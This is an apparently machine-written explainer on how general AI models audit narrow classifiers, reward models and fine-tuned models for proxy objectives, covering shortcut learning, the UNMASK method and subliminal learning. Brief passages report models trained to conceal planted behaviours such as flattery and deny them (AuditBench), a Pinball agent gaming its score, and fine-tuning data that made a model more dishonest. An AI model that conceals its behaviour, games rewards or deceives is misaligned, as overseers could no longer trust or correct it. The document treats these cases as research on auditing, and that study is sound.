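# Using general AI models to find unintended objectives in narrowly trained systems

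## What narrow systems learn instead of the intended task

A narrow machine learning system is a program that developers train for one job, such as sorting photographs, grading a chatbot's answers or playing a game. The developers supply examples and a way of scoring outputs, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the score is high. Because nobody writes the program's rule directly, training can produce any rule that scores well, including rules the developers never thought of. Auditing a system for unintended objectives means finding out which rule it learned. Researchers now give part of that work to general AI models. These are large language models, many of which also handle images, and they can read training data, write code and run experiments.

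The *target* is the narrow system under audit. It may be a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories; a reward model, which scores another model's answers; a policy, which chooses actions in a game or simulation; or a language model after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small specialised dataset. The *auditor* is the general model, alone or with tools, that looks for what the target has learned. The *intended objective* is what the developers wanted the target's outputs to depend on. A *proxy objective* is something else the outputs depend on, which agreed with the intended objective during training. A proxy often depends on a *cue*, a feature of the input that can be named, such as a word, a background or the length of a text. These terms don't imply that the target wants anything. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) credit a system with a goal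 whenever its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally.

### Cows, grass and the limits of a test score

Suppose a developer wants a program that recognises cows, and collects 500 photos with a cow and 500 without. Cows mostly stand in pastures, so grass appears in 490 of the cow photos and only 10 of the others. A program that checks only for grass, and answers "cow" whenever it finds some, is right on 490 photos of each kind, or 98% of the total. A program that does recognise cows but misclassifies 20 blurry photos gets the same score. However, the grass detector would miss every cow standing on a sandy beach.

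The two rules give different answers on only 20 of the photographs, ten of cows without grass and ten of grassy scenes without a cow. These are *distinguishing inputs*, meaning that the intended objective and the proxy require different outputs for them. Both rules give the same answer on the other 980, so training that compares answers with labels does not favour either rule on those photographs.

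Testing on randomly held-out data, the usual safeguard, doesn't help much here. A thousand new photos from the same source will again contain about 20 distinguishing inputs, and the grass detector will again score about 98%. A higher score would give some information. A program that made only five errors on those photos must have got at least 15 of the 20 distinguishing inputs right, so it cannot be a pure grass detector. But if the developer had photographed every cow on grass and everything else off it, there would be no distinguishing inputs, and no score on data from that source could show whether the program detects cows or grass.

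Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Their training images showed stars only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. A simple neural network learned to go by location. It passed a test with the same layout but did no better than chance once the shapes appeared elsewhere. Similar failures occur with real photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) showed photographs of cows on beaches that the recognition software of the day missed or labelled badly.

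The 20 exceptions may not stop a network from relying on grass. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing size to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photos, where hair colour was correlated with gender. They gave the rare combinations extra weight in training. The smallest network got 25.6% of new photos wrong in the group it served worst. Larger networks fitted every training photo perfectly, but their error on the worst group rose above 60%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that a large network can use the cue for most of the data and memorise the exceptions one by one. In the cow example, such a network would detect grass and memorise the 20 exceptions. It would score 100% on the training photos and about 98% on new ones, but would still fail on new photos taken on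 sand. In the paper's simulations, the harm from size vanished when the common and rare groups were equally large.

When grass and cows both predict the label, a network may learn to detect grass partly because it is easier to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how well a feature predicts the label separately from how easily a network can learn it, and found that networks can rely on the easier feature even when a harder one predicts better. Chance also affects what a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeated the same training runs, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. An audit result for one model therefore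 doesn't automatically carry over to another trained the same way.

Bigger datasets have not eliminated the problem, and the cue can be one that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a standard set of photographs so that each category tended to have its own JPEG compression setting. As they strengthened the link between category and setting, accuracy rose on test photos recompressed in the same way and fell on the original ones. Someone who tested only on the recompressed photos would have concluded that the classifier was improving.

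### A horse, a source tag and a Ferrari

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers with excellent test accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare classifiers. It used heatmaps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to each answer. For horse pictures, the heatmap of a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while that of an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a small source tag.

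They then tested this by editing the images. Removing the tag from horse pictures sharply weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A wider analysis of the same classifier found several strategies, including one that relied on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. A target can easily have more than one proxy, so finding one doesn't mean there are no others.

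### Three different faults

In the cow example, every label was correct, but the program learned the wrong rule from them. Other failures look similar from the outside but need a different fix.

Sometimes the training signal itself is wrong. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network that played the Atari game Pinball at better than human level. It ignored the flippers, brought the ball near a scoring switch, and nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. The network had maximised the game's score, which was a poor reward if the developers wanted good pinball. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming. More training with the same reward would only entrench the behaviour, so the developers have to change the reward.

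In the cow example, the training signal was right but the system generalised wrongly from it. When a system with this fault competently pursues the wrong goal, the fault is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates sums such as *j* + *o* − 6, first asking the user for the two unknown values. Every sample was correct. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" The rule "ask something before answering" had fitted all ten samples as well as the intended rule did. The remedy is more varied examples, including inputs on which the two rules lead to different behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that goal misgeneralisation can occur in reinforcement learning when such inputs are rare enough. Developers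 can also specify a goal badly and then get a system that generalises badly from it, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out.

A language model, unlike a cow detector, can also hide a proxy by denying what it does. Auditors then can't rely on the easiest test, which is to ask the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to show one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it. Because the researchers trained this concealment deliberately, the models are good practice material for auditors but poor evidence of how often concealment arises by itself.

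### Using a cue, and using it wrongly

It is easy to confuse three claims: that a cue correlates with a label in the data, that the target system uses the cue, and that it shouldn't. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates the first from the second. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may support or contradict the other, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. This correlation doesn't show that a classifier trained on the data uses the word. To test what classifiers use, Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspect features out of the text and checked whether the predictions changed. They found that one classifier, BERT, relied on cues for contradiction that did not affect the predictions of another, RoBERTa. In a separate task, judging whether reviews were positive, they found no exploited cues.

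No experiment on the target can establish the third claim. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered chest X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a neural network could tell images from the two apart with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, and random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

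Whether such a network is wrong to use the hospital as a cue depends on what its developers meant to build. Base rates are legitimate information for a tool that sorts the queue at those two hospitals, but they are only a proxy if the tool is meant to read lungs and will be used elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues recommend that developers write down their expectations as a "contract", an explicit statement about behaviour that a test can prove false. For the cow detector, the contract might be that changing the background while leaving the animal alone must not change the answer. Without such a statement, an auditor can report that the answer depends on grass but has no grounds for calling that a defect.

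### What a general model brings to the search

Once somebody suspects that a cow classifier relies on grass, they can easily check by sorting the test photos by whether they contain grass and scoring each group separately. Coming up with the suspicion is harder. A general model has an advantage over a purely statistical tool here because it has learned from its own training that cows live in pastures and that the pasture isn't part of the cow. It can state a suspicion in words that a developer can accept or dispute, and then turn it into a test. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model write each suspected cue as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) let a general model generate and edit pictures to test its own hypotheses. One finding was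 that CLIP, a widely used image model, recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them.

The same background knowledge can mislead general models, which also learn from data and pick up cues of their own. *SpurLens* (2025) gives the example of a model that reported a bird in a picture because it contained a bird feeder. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the small, older model LLaVA-1.6-7B reported objects that were not there in 56–65% of pictures designed to suggest them. That rate doesn't show how often the strongest current auditors make this error, but the error matters because an auditor that takes grass as a sign of cows is less likely to flag the same mistake in the target.

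A second auditing model may not provide an independent check, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases. These results come from exam questions, so applying them to audits is an inference, though a reasonable one.

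### Evidence, access and marking the auditor's work

An auditor can draw on the training data, the target's behaviour and its internals. The training data show which cues the target could have learned, and reading them requires no access to the target. Behaviour shows which cues affect the outputs, at least on the inputs tested. Observing it requires only *black-box access*, in which the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. *White-box access* adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes while producing an output. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also describes levels of access in between, such as seeing the probabilities behind each output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about training data separately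 from access to the model.

A model's internals may point to a cue that nobody had thought to test, but they are easy to over-interpret. An auditor might be able to recover the hospital's identity from a medical model's activations, but *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it. Testing that requires changing the cue and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

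An auditor's findings on an ordinary target can't be checked directly because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Researchers therefore build targets with a *planted objective*, a cue dependence or behaviour that they put in on purpose, and check the audit against it. Li and colleagues made 130 such image models, and Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for the same purpose. *Recall* is the share of the proxies present that the audit finds, and the *false positive rate* is the share of sound targets that it wrongly flags. Suppose 20 cow detectors each depend on grass and 20 others depend on no such cue. An auditor that flags 15 of the first group and 3 of the second has a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 15%.

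An evaluation of an auditor can easily leave out the false alarm rate. An auditor that accused every cow detector of relying on grass would have perfect recall on the 20 bad ones, and its errors would show up only on the 20 sound ones. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a planted behaviour, so success on them measures recall but not the false alarm rate.

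## Finding suspect cues in the training data

An auditor can read the training data before anyone has trained the target, but the volume makes this difficult. CivilComments, a set of online comments that people have rated as toxic or not, has about 269,000 training examples. A language model can look at a few dozen of them at a time and suggest patterns, but a pattern that stands out in forty comments is often a coincidence. Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* therefore uses a language model only to suggest patterns, then runs ordinary statistical tests on thousands of examples to filter out the coincidences.

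### From examples to rules

Ravuru and Srivastava drew 5,000 examples from MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, split equally among its three labels: entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction and neutral. They removed the labels and gave the examples to GPT-4o in batches of 40. In the prompt, they explained the task and asked for at most five patterns per batch that recur in the text but are irrelevant to the right answer.

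Hiding the labels from the model is a sensible precaution, because anyone who sees two small groups of sentences can find something that separates them. A model that sees the sentences unsorted can still propose ways in which they vary, but it can't tailor its proposals to the labels.

GPT-4o had to describe each suspected cue and write one line of Python that returns true or false for any example. One rule checks whether the two sentences share more than half the words of the shorter one, and another checks whether the second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first. Code takes almost no compute to run on 5,000 examples and gives the same result every time. Language models are less reliable at such checks. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked three of them whether ten simple features were present in a text, the best agreed with the code 93.9% of the time and the worst 79.3%. On rules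 that combined two conditions, the worst agreed only 58.2% of the time.

The batches yielded 625 candidates, many of them repeats and some broken. Removing candidates with near-identical descriptions left 395. Ravuru and Srivastava then ran each rule on the batch it came from and gave the results to a second model, Qwen3-32B, which judged whether the code matched its description. GPT-4o rewrote the rules that failed, for up to two rounds, and 301 rules eventually passed. Merging rules that were both similarly worded and true of largely the same examples left 172.

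This repair step lets some errors through. In a run on film reviews, one surviving rule supposedly detected the word "favorite" in a negated context, but it predicted a *positive* review. The printed code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the text, including inside "know" and "now". A review of a couple of hundred words will nearly always contain those letters, so in effect the rule just detects the word "favorite". Anyone acting on a finding should read the code as well as the description.

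### Which rules go with a label

The next step is to measure how strongly each rule goes with each label. Take an invented dataset in which a cue appears in 300 of 1,000 contradictions and in 130 of 1,000 other examples:

| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 300 | 700 |
| Other labels | 130 | 870 |

Among contradictions, the odds of finding the cue are 300 to 700, or 0.429. Among the others, they are 130 to 870, or 0.149. The *odds ratio* is the first number divided by the second, about 2.87. A value of 1 would mean that the cue and the label are unrelated.

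The odds ratio doesn't depend on how many examples of each label the dataset contains. Doubling the second row leaves it at 2.87 but lowers the rule's *precision*, the share of cue-bearing examples that are contradictions, from 70% to 54%. The real MNLI figures are similar. Ravuru and Srivastava give an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", but in their full results that figure belongs to a rule covering 21 negation words in the second sentence of each pair. The rule is true of 32% of contradictions and has a precision of 53%.

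An odds ratio alone can't rule out luck. A cue found in three contradictions and one other example would have an odds ratio of about 3, but four coin tosses produce three or more heads 31% of the time. Ravuru and Srivastava use Fisher's exact test to deal with this. In the invented dataset, 430 of the 2,000 examples contain the cue. If someone dealt out the labels at random, the chance that exactly *k* of those 430 would land among the contradictions is

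P(*k*) = C(1000, *k*) × C(1000, 430 − *k*) / C(2000, 430),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up P(*k*) for every *k* from 300 upwards gives the p-value, the probability of a link at least this strong arising by chance. (A two-sided test also counts equally unlikely results in the other direction.) Random dealing would put about 215 cue-bearing examples among the contradictions, give or take 9, so 300 is far beyond luck.

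With 172 rules and three labels, there are 516 such tests, one for each pair of rule and label. Even if no rule were related to any label, about 26 tests could pass a 5% threshold by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the last one, at position *k*, that is no larger than (*k*/516) × 0.05. It accepts the pair with that p-value and all the pairs before it, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted pairs to about 5%. The largest p-value to pass in Ravuru and Srivastava's run was 0.00399.

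They ran these tests on 70% of the examples and also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Rules that passed had to pass again on the other 30%. They then discarded rules that were true of more than 90% of a label's examples, because these probably restate the label's definition. They also discarded rules with a precision below 35%, which is barely better than the one in three expected from guessing. When several rules tended to be true together, they kept the best one. They chose the final ten using a score that gave equal weight to the log odds ratio, precision and *coverage*, the share of the label's examples that a rule is true of.

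The ten rules include three versions of word overlap, which goes with entailment; several kinds of negation and absolute wording, which go with contradiction; and the length rule, which goes with neutral. Researchers had already found these weaknesses of MNLI by hand. The match is reassuring, but it is not a very hard test, because GPT-4o may well have been trained on their papers. Proposing and repairing the rules cost about $2.40. A rerun with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, found the same three families of cue for about $3.

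### What single words miss

CivilComments offers a better test. Human annotators marked which comments mention any of eight identity categories: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. A toxicity classifier may learn to treat mentions of some of these groups as a sign of toxicity, so an auditor would want to find these cues.

One method that takes little compute is to score single words by how much more often they occur with the label "toxic" than chance would predict. Ravuru and Srivastava's ten highest-scoring words were all insults and covered none of the eight identity categories. The ten rules from UNMASK covered every category except male and female, although GPT-4o never saw the identity labels.

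This comparison somewhat favors UNMASK, because each of its rules can include dozens of words, while the word list has only ten in total. One rule included Black, white, Christian and Muslim. In a more informative comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava used the cues from each method to build a balanced dataset, retrained the last layer of a BERT classifier on it, and measured accuracy in the worst of the 16 combinations of identity and label. Accuracy was 59.0% without any correction, 68.2% with single words that had passed the same statistical tests, and 71.8% with UNMASK's rules. The language model's suggestions without those tests reached only 65.1%, so the tests contributed at least as much to the improvement as the suggestions did. With a different correction method, single words did better than UNMASK's rules, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

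One of UNMASK's ten rules was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what "toxic" means, but the statistics give no way to tell a cue like that from the mention of a religion.

### Preference data

Developers train reward models on preference data, in which someone has chosen one answer to a prompt over another. That choice can serve as the label. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models with six subsets, and looked for rules that separate chosen from rejected answers.

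In the safety subset 61 rules passed, and the top one had an odds ratio of 161. The paper's main text attributes this ratio to apologetic refusals, but the full listing shows a narrower rule that combines a prompt about personal information with a refusal phrase in the answer. Apologetic language by itself has an odds ratio of 25.5. The top rule's precision is 1.00, so it had practically no counterexamples. Its odds ratio therefore involves dividing by a number close to zero, and is better read as a sign of a very strong association than as a measurement. The cue is not obviously a fault, since the benchmark's makers presumably wanted models to decline to hand over someone's personal details. The risk is that a reward model learns to score answers higher for containing the words "I'm sorry", whatever the context.

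Other results are easier to judge. In the maths subset, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with chosen answers (odds ratio 22.7), though it does nothing to make a solution correct. In the Focus subset, answers of more than 300 words tended to lose (6.39). In the Ties subset, answers that named a Harry Potter house tended to win (3.60). Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the Harry Potter result to noise from one topic. It still passed the replication test because the held-out examples came from the same collection and had the same quirk.

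All 95 candidates failed in Precise_IF, the subset about following exact instructions. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether the subset has no surface cues or has cues that their rules can't express. An auditor who gets an empty list can't tell which is true either.

### Describing a difference in words

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topic and style are hard to express in a line of Python. An older line of work uses natural language instead of code. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) defined the task as finding a statement, such as "is military-related", that is true more often of samples from one collection of text than of samples from another. The two collections could be the contradictions and everything else, or chosen and rejected answers.

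In the usual version, a language model reads samples from both sides and proposes differences. Unlike GPT-4o in UNMASK, it is told which side each text came from. This lets it look directly for differences that matter, but can also lead it to mistake a coincidence for a real difference, so checking each proposal on fresh texts is even more important.

Another option is to search with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features out of a longer list. This encourages each feature to capture one recurring pattern. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied this method to seven preference datasets. For each pair of answers, they turned both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the answers' content, and subtracted one from the other. The autoencoder then described each difference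 using 32 features, of which about four were active per pair.

A feature at this stage is only a number. To name it, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was large and wrote down what distinguished the answers. A second model applied that description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues kept it only if the judgements correlated with the feature's actual values. On average about 20 of the 32 features passed. The last step, a logistic regression, estimated how each feature affects the chance that people prefer answer A:

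Pr(A preferred) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ).

Here *z* is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the total into a probability. Because length has its own term, β measures what the feature adds apart from differences in length.

On LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and the preferred alternative was often unsafe. In another dataset, Community Alignment, stressing environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn to penalize the subject in every context.

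Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder's features with those from Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model with individual pairs and clusters its suggestions. Of 50 features from each method, 43 from the autoencoder and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI were statistically significant predictors of preferences. The prompting method missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers, and tended to produce broad principles where the autoencoder found specific habits. On one safety dataset, however, the prompting method's features did better when both sets were included in the same regression. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also reports finding larger differences at lower cost than two language-model baselines, both built for that paper.

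Executable rules are the better choice for cues of exact wording, length or formatting, because anyone can rerun them and the same rule can later select the texts to edit when testing the target. Having a language model read both collections is simplest when they are small or the suspected difference is in tone or topic. A sparse autoencoder is worth the extra work on a large set of preference pairs when nobody has a hypothesis and the cue may appear in only a tenth of the pairs. However, the embeddings it relies on are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues excluded maths and coding questions. On average, their features captured 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of human preferences.

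### Cues the target ignores, and traits nobody can read

The top-ranked rule for MNLI matched pairs whose first sentence had a word like "always" or "every" and whose second had a word like "never" or "no". Its odds ratio was 10.01, the highest of the ten, but it covered only 1% of contradictions. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited the pattern out, their two classifiers' predictions did not change measurably, although only 27 pairs were usable for that test. Some of the cues found by searching the data will therefore have no effect on the trained model's predictions.

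The opposite error, in which a dataset looks clean but changes the target anyway, is harder to guard against. It is a particular worry with fine-tuned language models, whose training data often consist of prompts and model answers with no label to test a rule against. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. The paper also reports a test on 64 datasets with known side effects, in which machine learning researchers predicted the effect in 63% of trials and a frontier language model in 86%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the task amounted to choosing between two possibilities, a shortlist that a real auditor would not have. The model's higher score is still a good reason to have both a model and a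 person read the data.

Some datasets may contain no cue that a reader could spot. The best-known case is *subliminal learning*, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits through Hidden Signals in Data* (*Nature*, 2026). *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a model to love owls, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove any continuation that refers to owls and fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. They train a control copy on numbers from a model without the instruction. The copy trained on the owl-loving model's output can develop a marked preference for owls, even though its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

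Later work suggests that better filters won't solve this. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the same transfer in eight new kinds of training task after filtering with fixed rules and GPT-4.1, and presents a method for blocking it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that traits have survived even a faithful paraphrase of the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the shifts. One of their datasets raised the rate at which the model Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o flagged anything in that dataset.

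Wang and colleagues did better by examining how the untrained target responds to the data. They averaged its internal activations over the training examples, added that average to its activations while it answered test questions, and checked which way its answers shifted. The method correctly predicted a rise for Reagan, though only to 22%, and came close for pandas (25.8% predicted, 30.0% after training). For New York City it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the true figure fell to 3.4%. The successes are also overstated, because Wang and colleagues tried adding the average at a range of strengths and reported the best result.

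How much an auditor should worry about subliminal learning depends on how the developers fine-tune. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in models with public weights. LoRA is a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One model, fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

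That makes subliminal learning less of a risk than the first reports implied, but LoRA is common and developers often keep the same system prompt. In the standard version of the experiment, which Nief and colleagues also used, the teacher and student start as the same model. If the target was trained on machine-written data, an auditor should therefore find out which model wrote it and what instructions that model had, because the text itself may contain no hint.

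## Testing whether a classifier uses a suspected cue

A search of the training data produces a list of suspected cues, but the classifier may not use any given one. Suppose that fences appear in 300 of the 500 cow photos and in 100 of the other 500. The odds ratio is 6, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet a network that has learned the shape of a cow gains little from also detecting fences, and a network that relies on grass may not need them either. The developers can't tell from the training photos which of these networks they have.

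An auditor can test whether the target relies on the fence by giving it two photos of a cow that are identical except that one has no fence. If the answer changes, the fence caused the change. Two inputs that differ in one cue and as little else as possible are called a *counterfactual pair*. A language model can write thousands of these pairs for text, but it often changes other things along with the cue, so much of the work is catching those changes.

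### Examples where the cue and the label disagree

UNMASK starts with a check that doesn't require editing any examples. Ravuru and Srivastava look for training examples that contain the cue but don't have the label it usually goes with. In MNLI, negation usually goes with contradiction, so the useful examples are pairs that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions. A classifier that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on examples without the cue.

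Suppose it does so on 60 of 500 examples with negation (12%) and 90 of 1,500 without (6%). The overall rate is 7.5%, and the test statistic is

*z* = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(0.075 × 0.925 × (1/500 + 1/1,500)) ≈ 4.4.

A cue passes if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, which here means a *z* above 2.33.

All ten MNLI cues passed for both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, so the check filtered out nothing. The check is easy to pass partly because the two groups of examples can differ in other ways. For example, photos with a fence but no cow may show sheep or horses. A good cow detector that ignores fences will still mistake a sheep for a cow more often than it mistakes a kitchen for one, so the fence would pass the check.

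### Edit, check and retry

The main test starts with examples that have both the cue and its usual label, such as contradictions that contain a negation. GPT-4o has to remove the cue from each one with as small a change as possible, while keeping the relationship between the sentences the same. The prompt forbids simply replacing the cue with a synonym.

Each edit must then pass two checks. The line of code that defines the cue must return false for the new text, and Qwen3-32B, which comes from a different developer than GPT-4o, must label the new pair correctly without being shown the expected label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o receives the feedback and its earlier attempts, and tries again up to three times.

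In one example, the first sentence says that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The second originally said that neither may, because "no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed it to say that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The sentences still contradict each other, but "cannot" is also a negation, and the edit passed only because that word isn't among the 21 in the rule. A classifier that responds to negation in general might barely change its answer after an edit like this, so the test could understate how much it relies on the cue.

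For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava measure the change in the probability that the target gives to the cue's usual label:

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text).

They call a cue exploited if the average Δ*p* is a drop of more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test, which divides the average change by its standard error, gives a p-value below 0.01.

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept the correct label: 49 of 50 on CivilComments and 45 of 50 on MNLI. The MNLI errors matter because even a perfect classifier should change its answer if an edit accidentally turns a contradiction into a neutral pair. Five such edits in 50 could lower the average probability by as much as 10 points, and most of the effects that the test found for contradiction cues were smaller than that. The five doubtful edits were borderline, such as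 "never" softened to "rarely", so their actual effect was probably well below 10 points. Still, with a threshold of 3 points, even a few such errors could affect the result.

### Nine cues on BERT, six on RoBERTa

BERT met the conditions for nine of the ten MNLI cues and RoBERTa for six, with the same verdicts in all three training runs of each. Word overlap had the largest effects. Four of the ten cues show the range of results (the p-values come from one run of each classifier):

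| Cue | Odds ratio in the data | Edited pairs | Average change on BERT (points) | p, BERT | p, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share over half the shorter one's words | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | below 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are", then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | 0.0025 | 0.91 |
| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

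Both classifiers received the same edited texts, so RoBERTa's results help check whether the edits were faulty. If the edits to the third cue had spoiled the contradictions, RoBERTa, the more accurate classifier, should also have become less confident. Its confidence hardly changed, so BERT's drop of 6.8 points probably comes from the cue. This comparison isn't possible for the six cues that changed both classifiers' confidence.

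The fourth cue ranked highest in the data search, but neither classifier met the conditions for it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that models can ignore a strong association, but the evidence is weak. BERT's average drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as for ordinary negation, which passed easily with 421 pairs. With 27 pairs, a true effect of the observed size had a 34% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level, and about a 15% chance at the 1% level that the test required. Roughly 120 pairs would have given it an 80% chance. Whether the classifiers use this cue is therefore unknown. The third cue is a better example of a correlation that one classifier uses and another doesn't.

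### Sentiment words

None of the cues tested on film reviews met the conditions. The search had found ten cues in each of two datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, nearly all of them lists of words such as "superb" or "awful". Five of the SST-2 cues and eight of the IMDB cues appeared in enough reviews to test on BERT. The average change was 0.26 points for SST-2 and 0.67 points for IMDB.

The result shows that BERT's answer stays the same when words like "superb" are removed but the review's opinion is unchanged, which is how a sentiment classifier should behave. It doesn't show that BERT ignores "superb", because the edit has to leave the review positive, so the new version will still praise the film in other words. All eight IMDB cues had passed the check without edits, so only the paired test separated them from the MNLI cues.

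### What removing the cues gained

Ravuru and Srivastava then tried to remove this reliance through training. They tested the MNLI classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first but only sometimes follows from it. Guessing would score 50%, and BERT scored 52.4%. BERT did worst on the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow. It was right less than 10% of the time in one of the three categories of these pairs and less than 6% in the other two.

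The best remedy was a version of *product of experts*. In this method, a small model predicts the label from the cues alone, and training adjusts BERT so that the two models' combined predictions fit the labels. Learning to use the cues then improves the fit less, because the small model already uses them. With extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label, the method raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0% and lowered its MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

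On CivilComments, retraining only the last layer worked best for both classifiers. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group from 55.7% to 72.1%, and BERT's by somewhat less. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with the same general method, but it relied on people to label the identity groups. But the paired tests contributed little to these gains. Leaving out the one cue that failed a stricter version of the test improved BERT's result by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between training runs.

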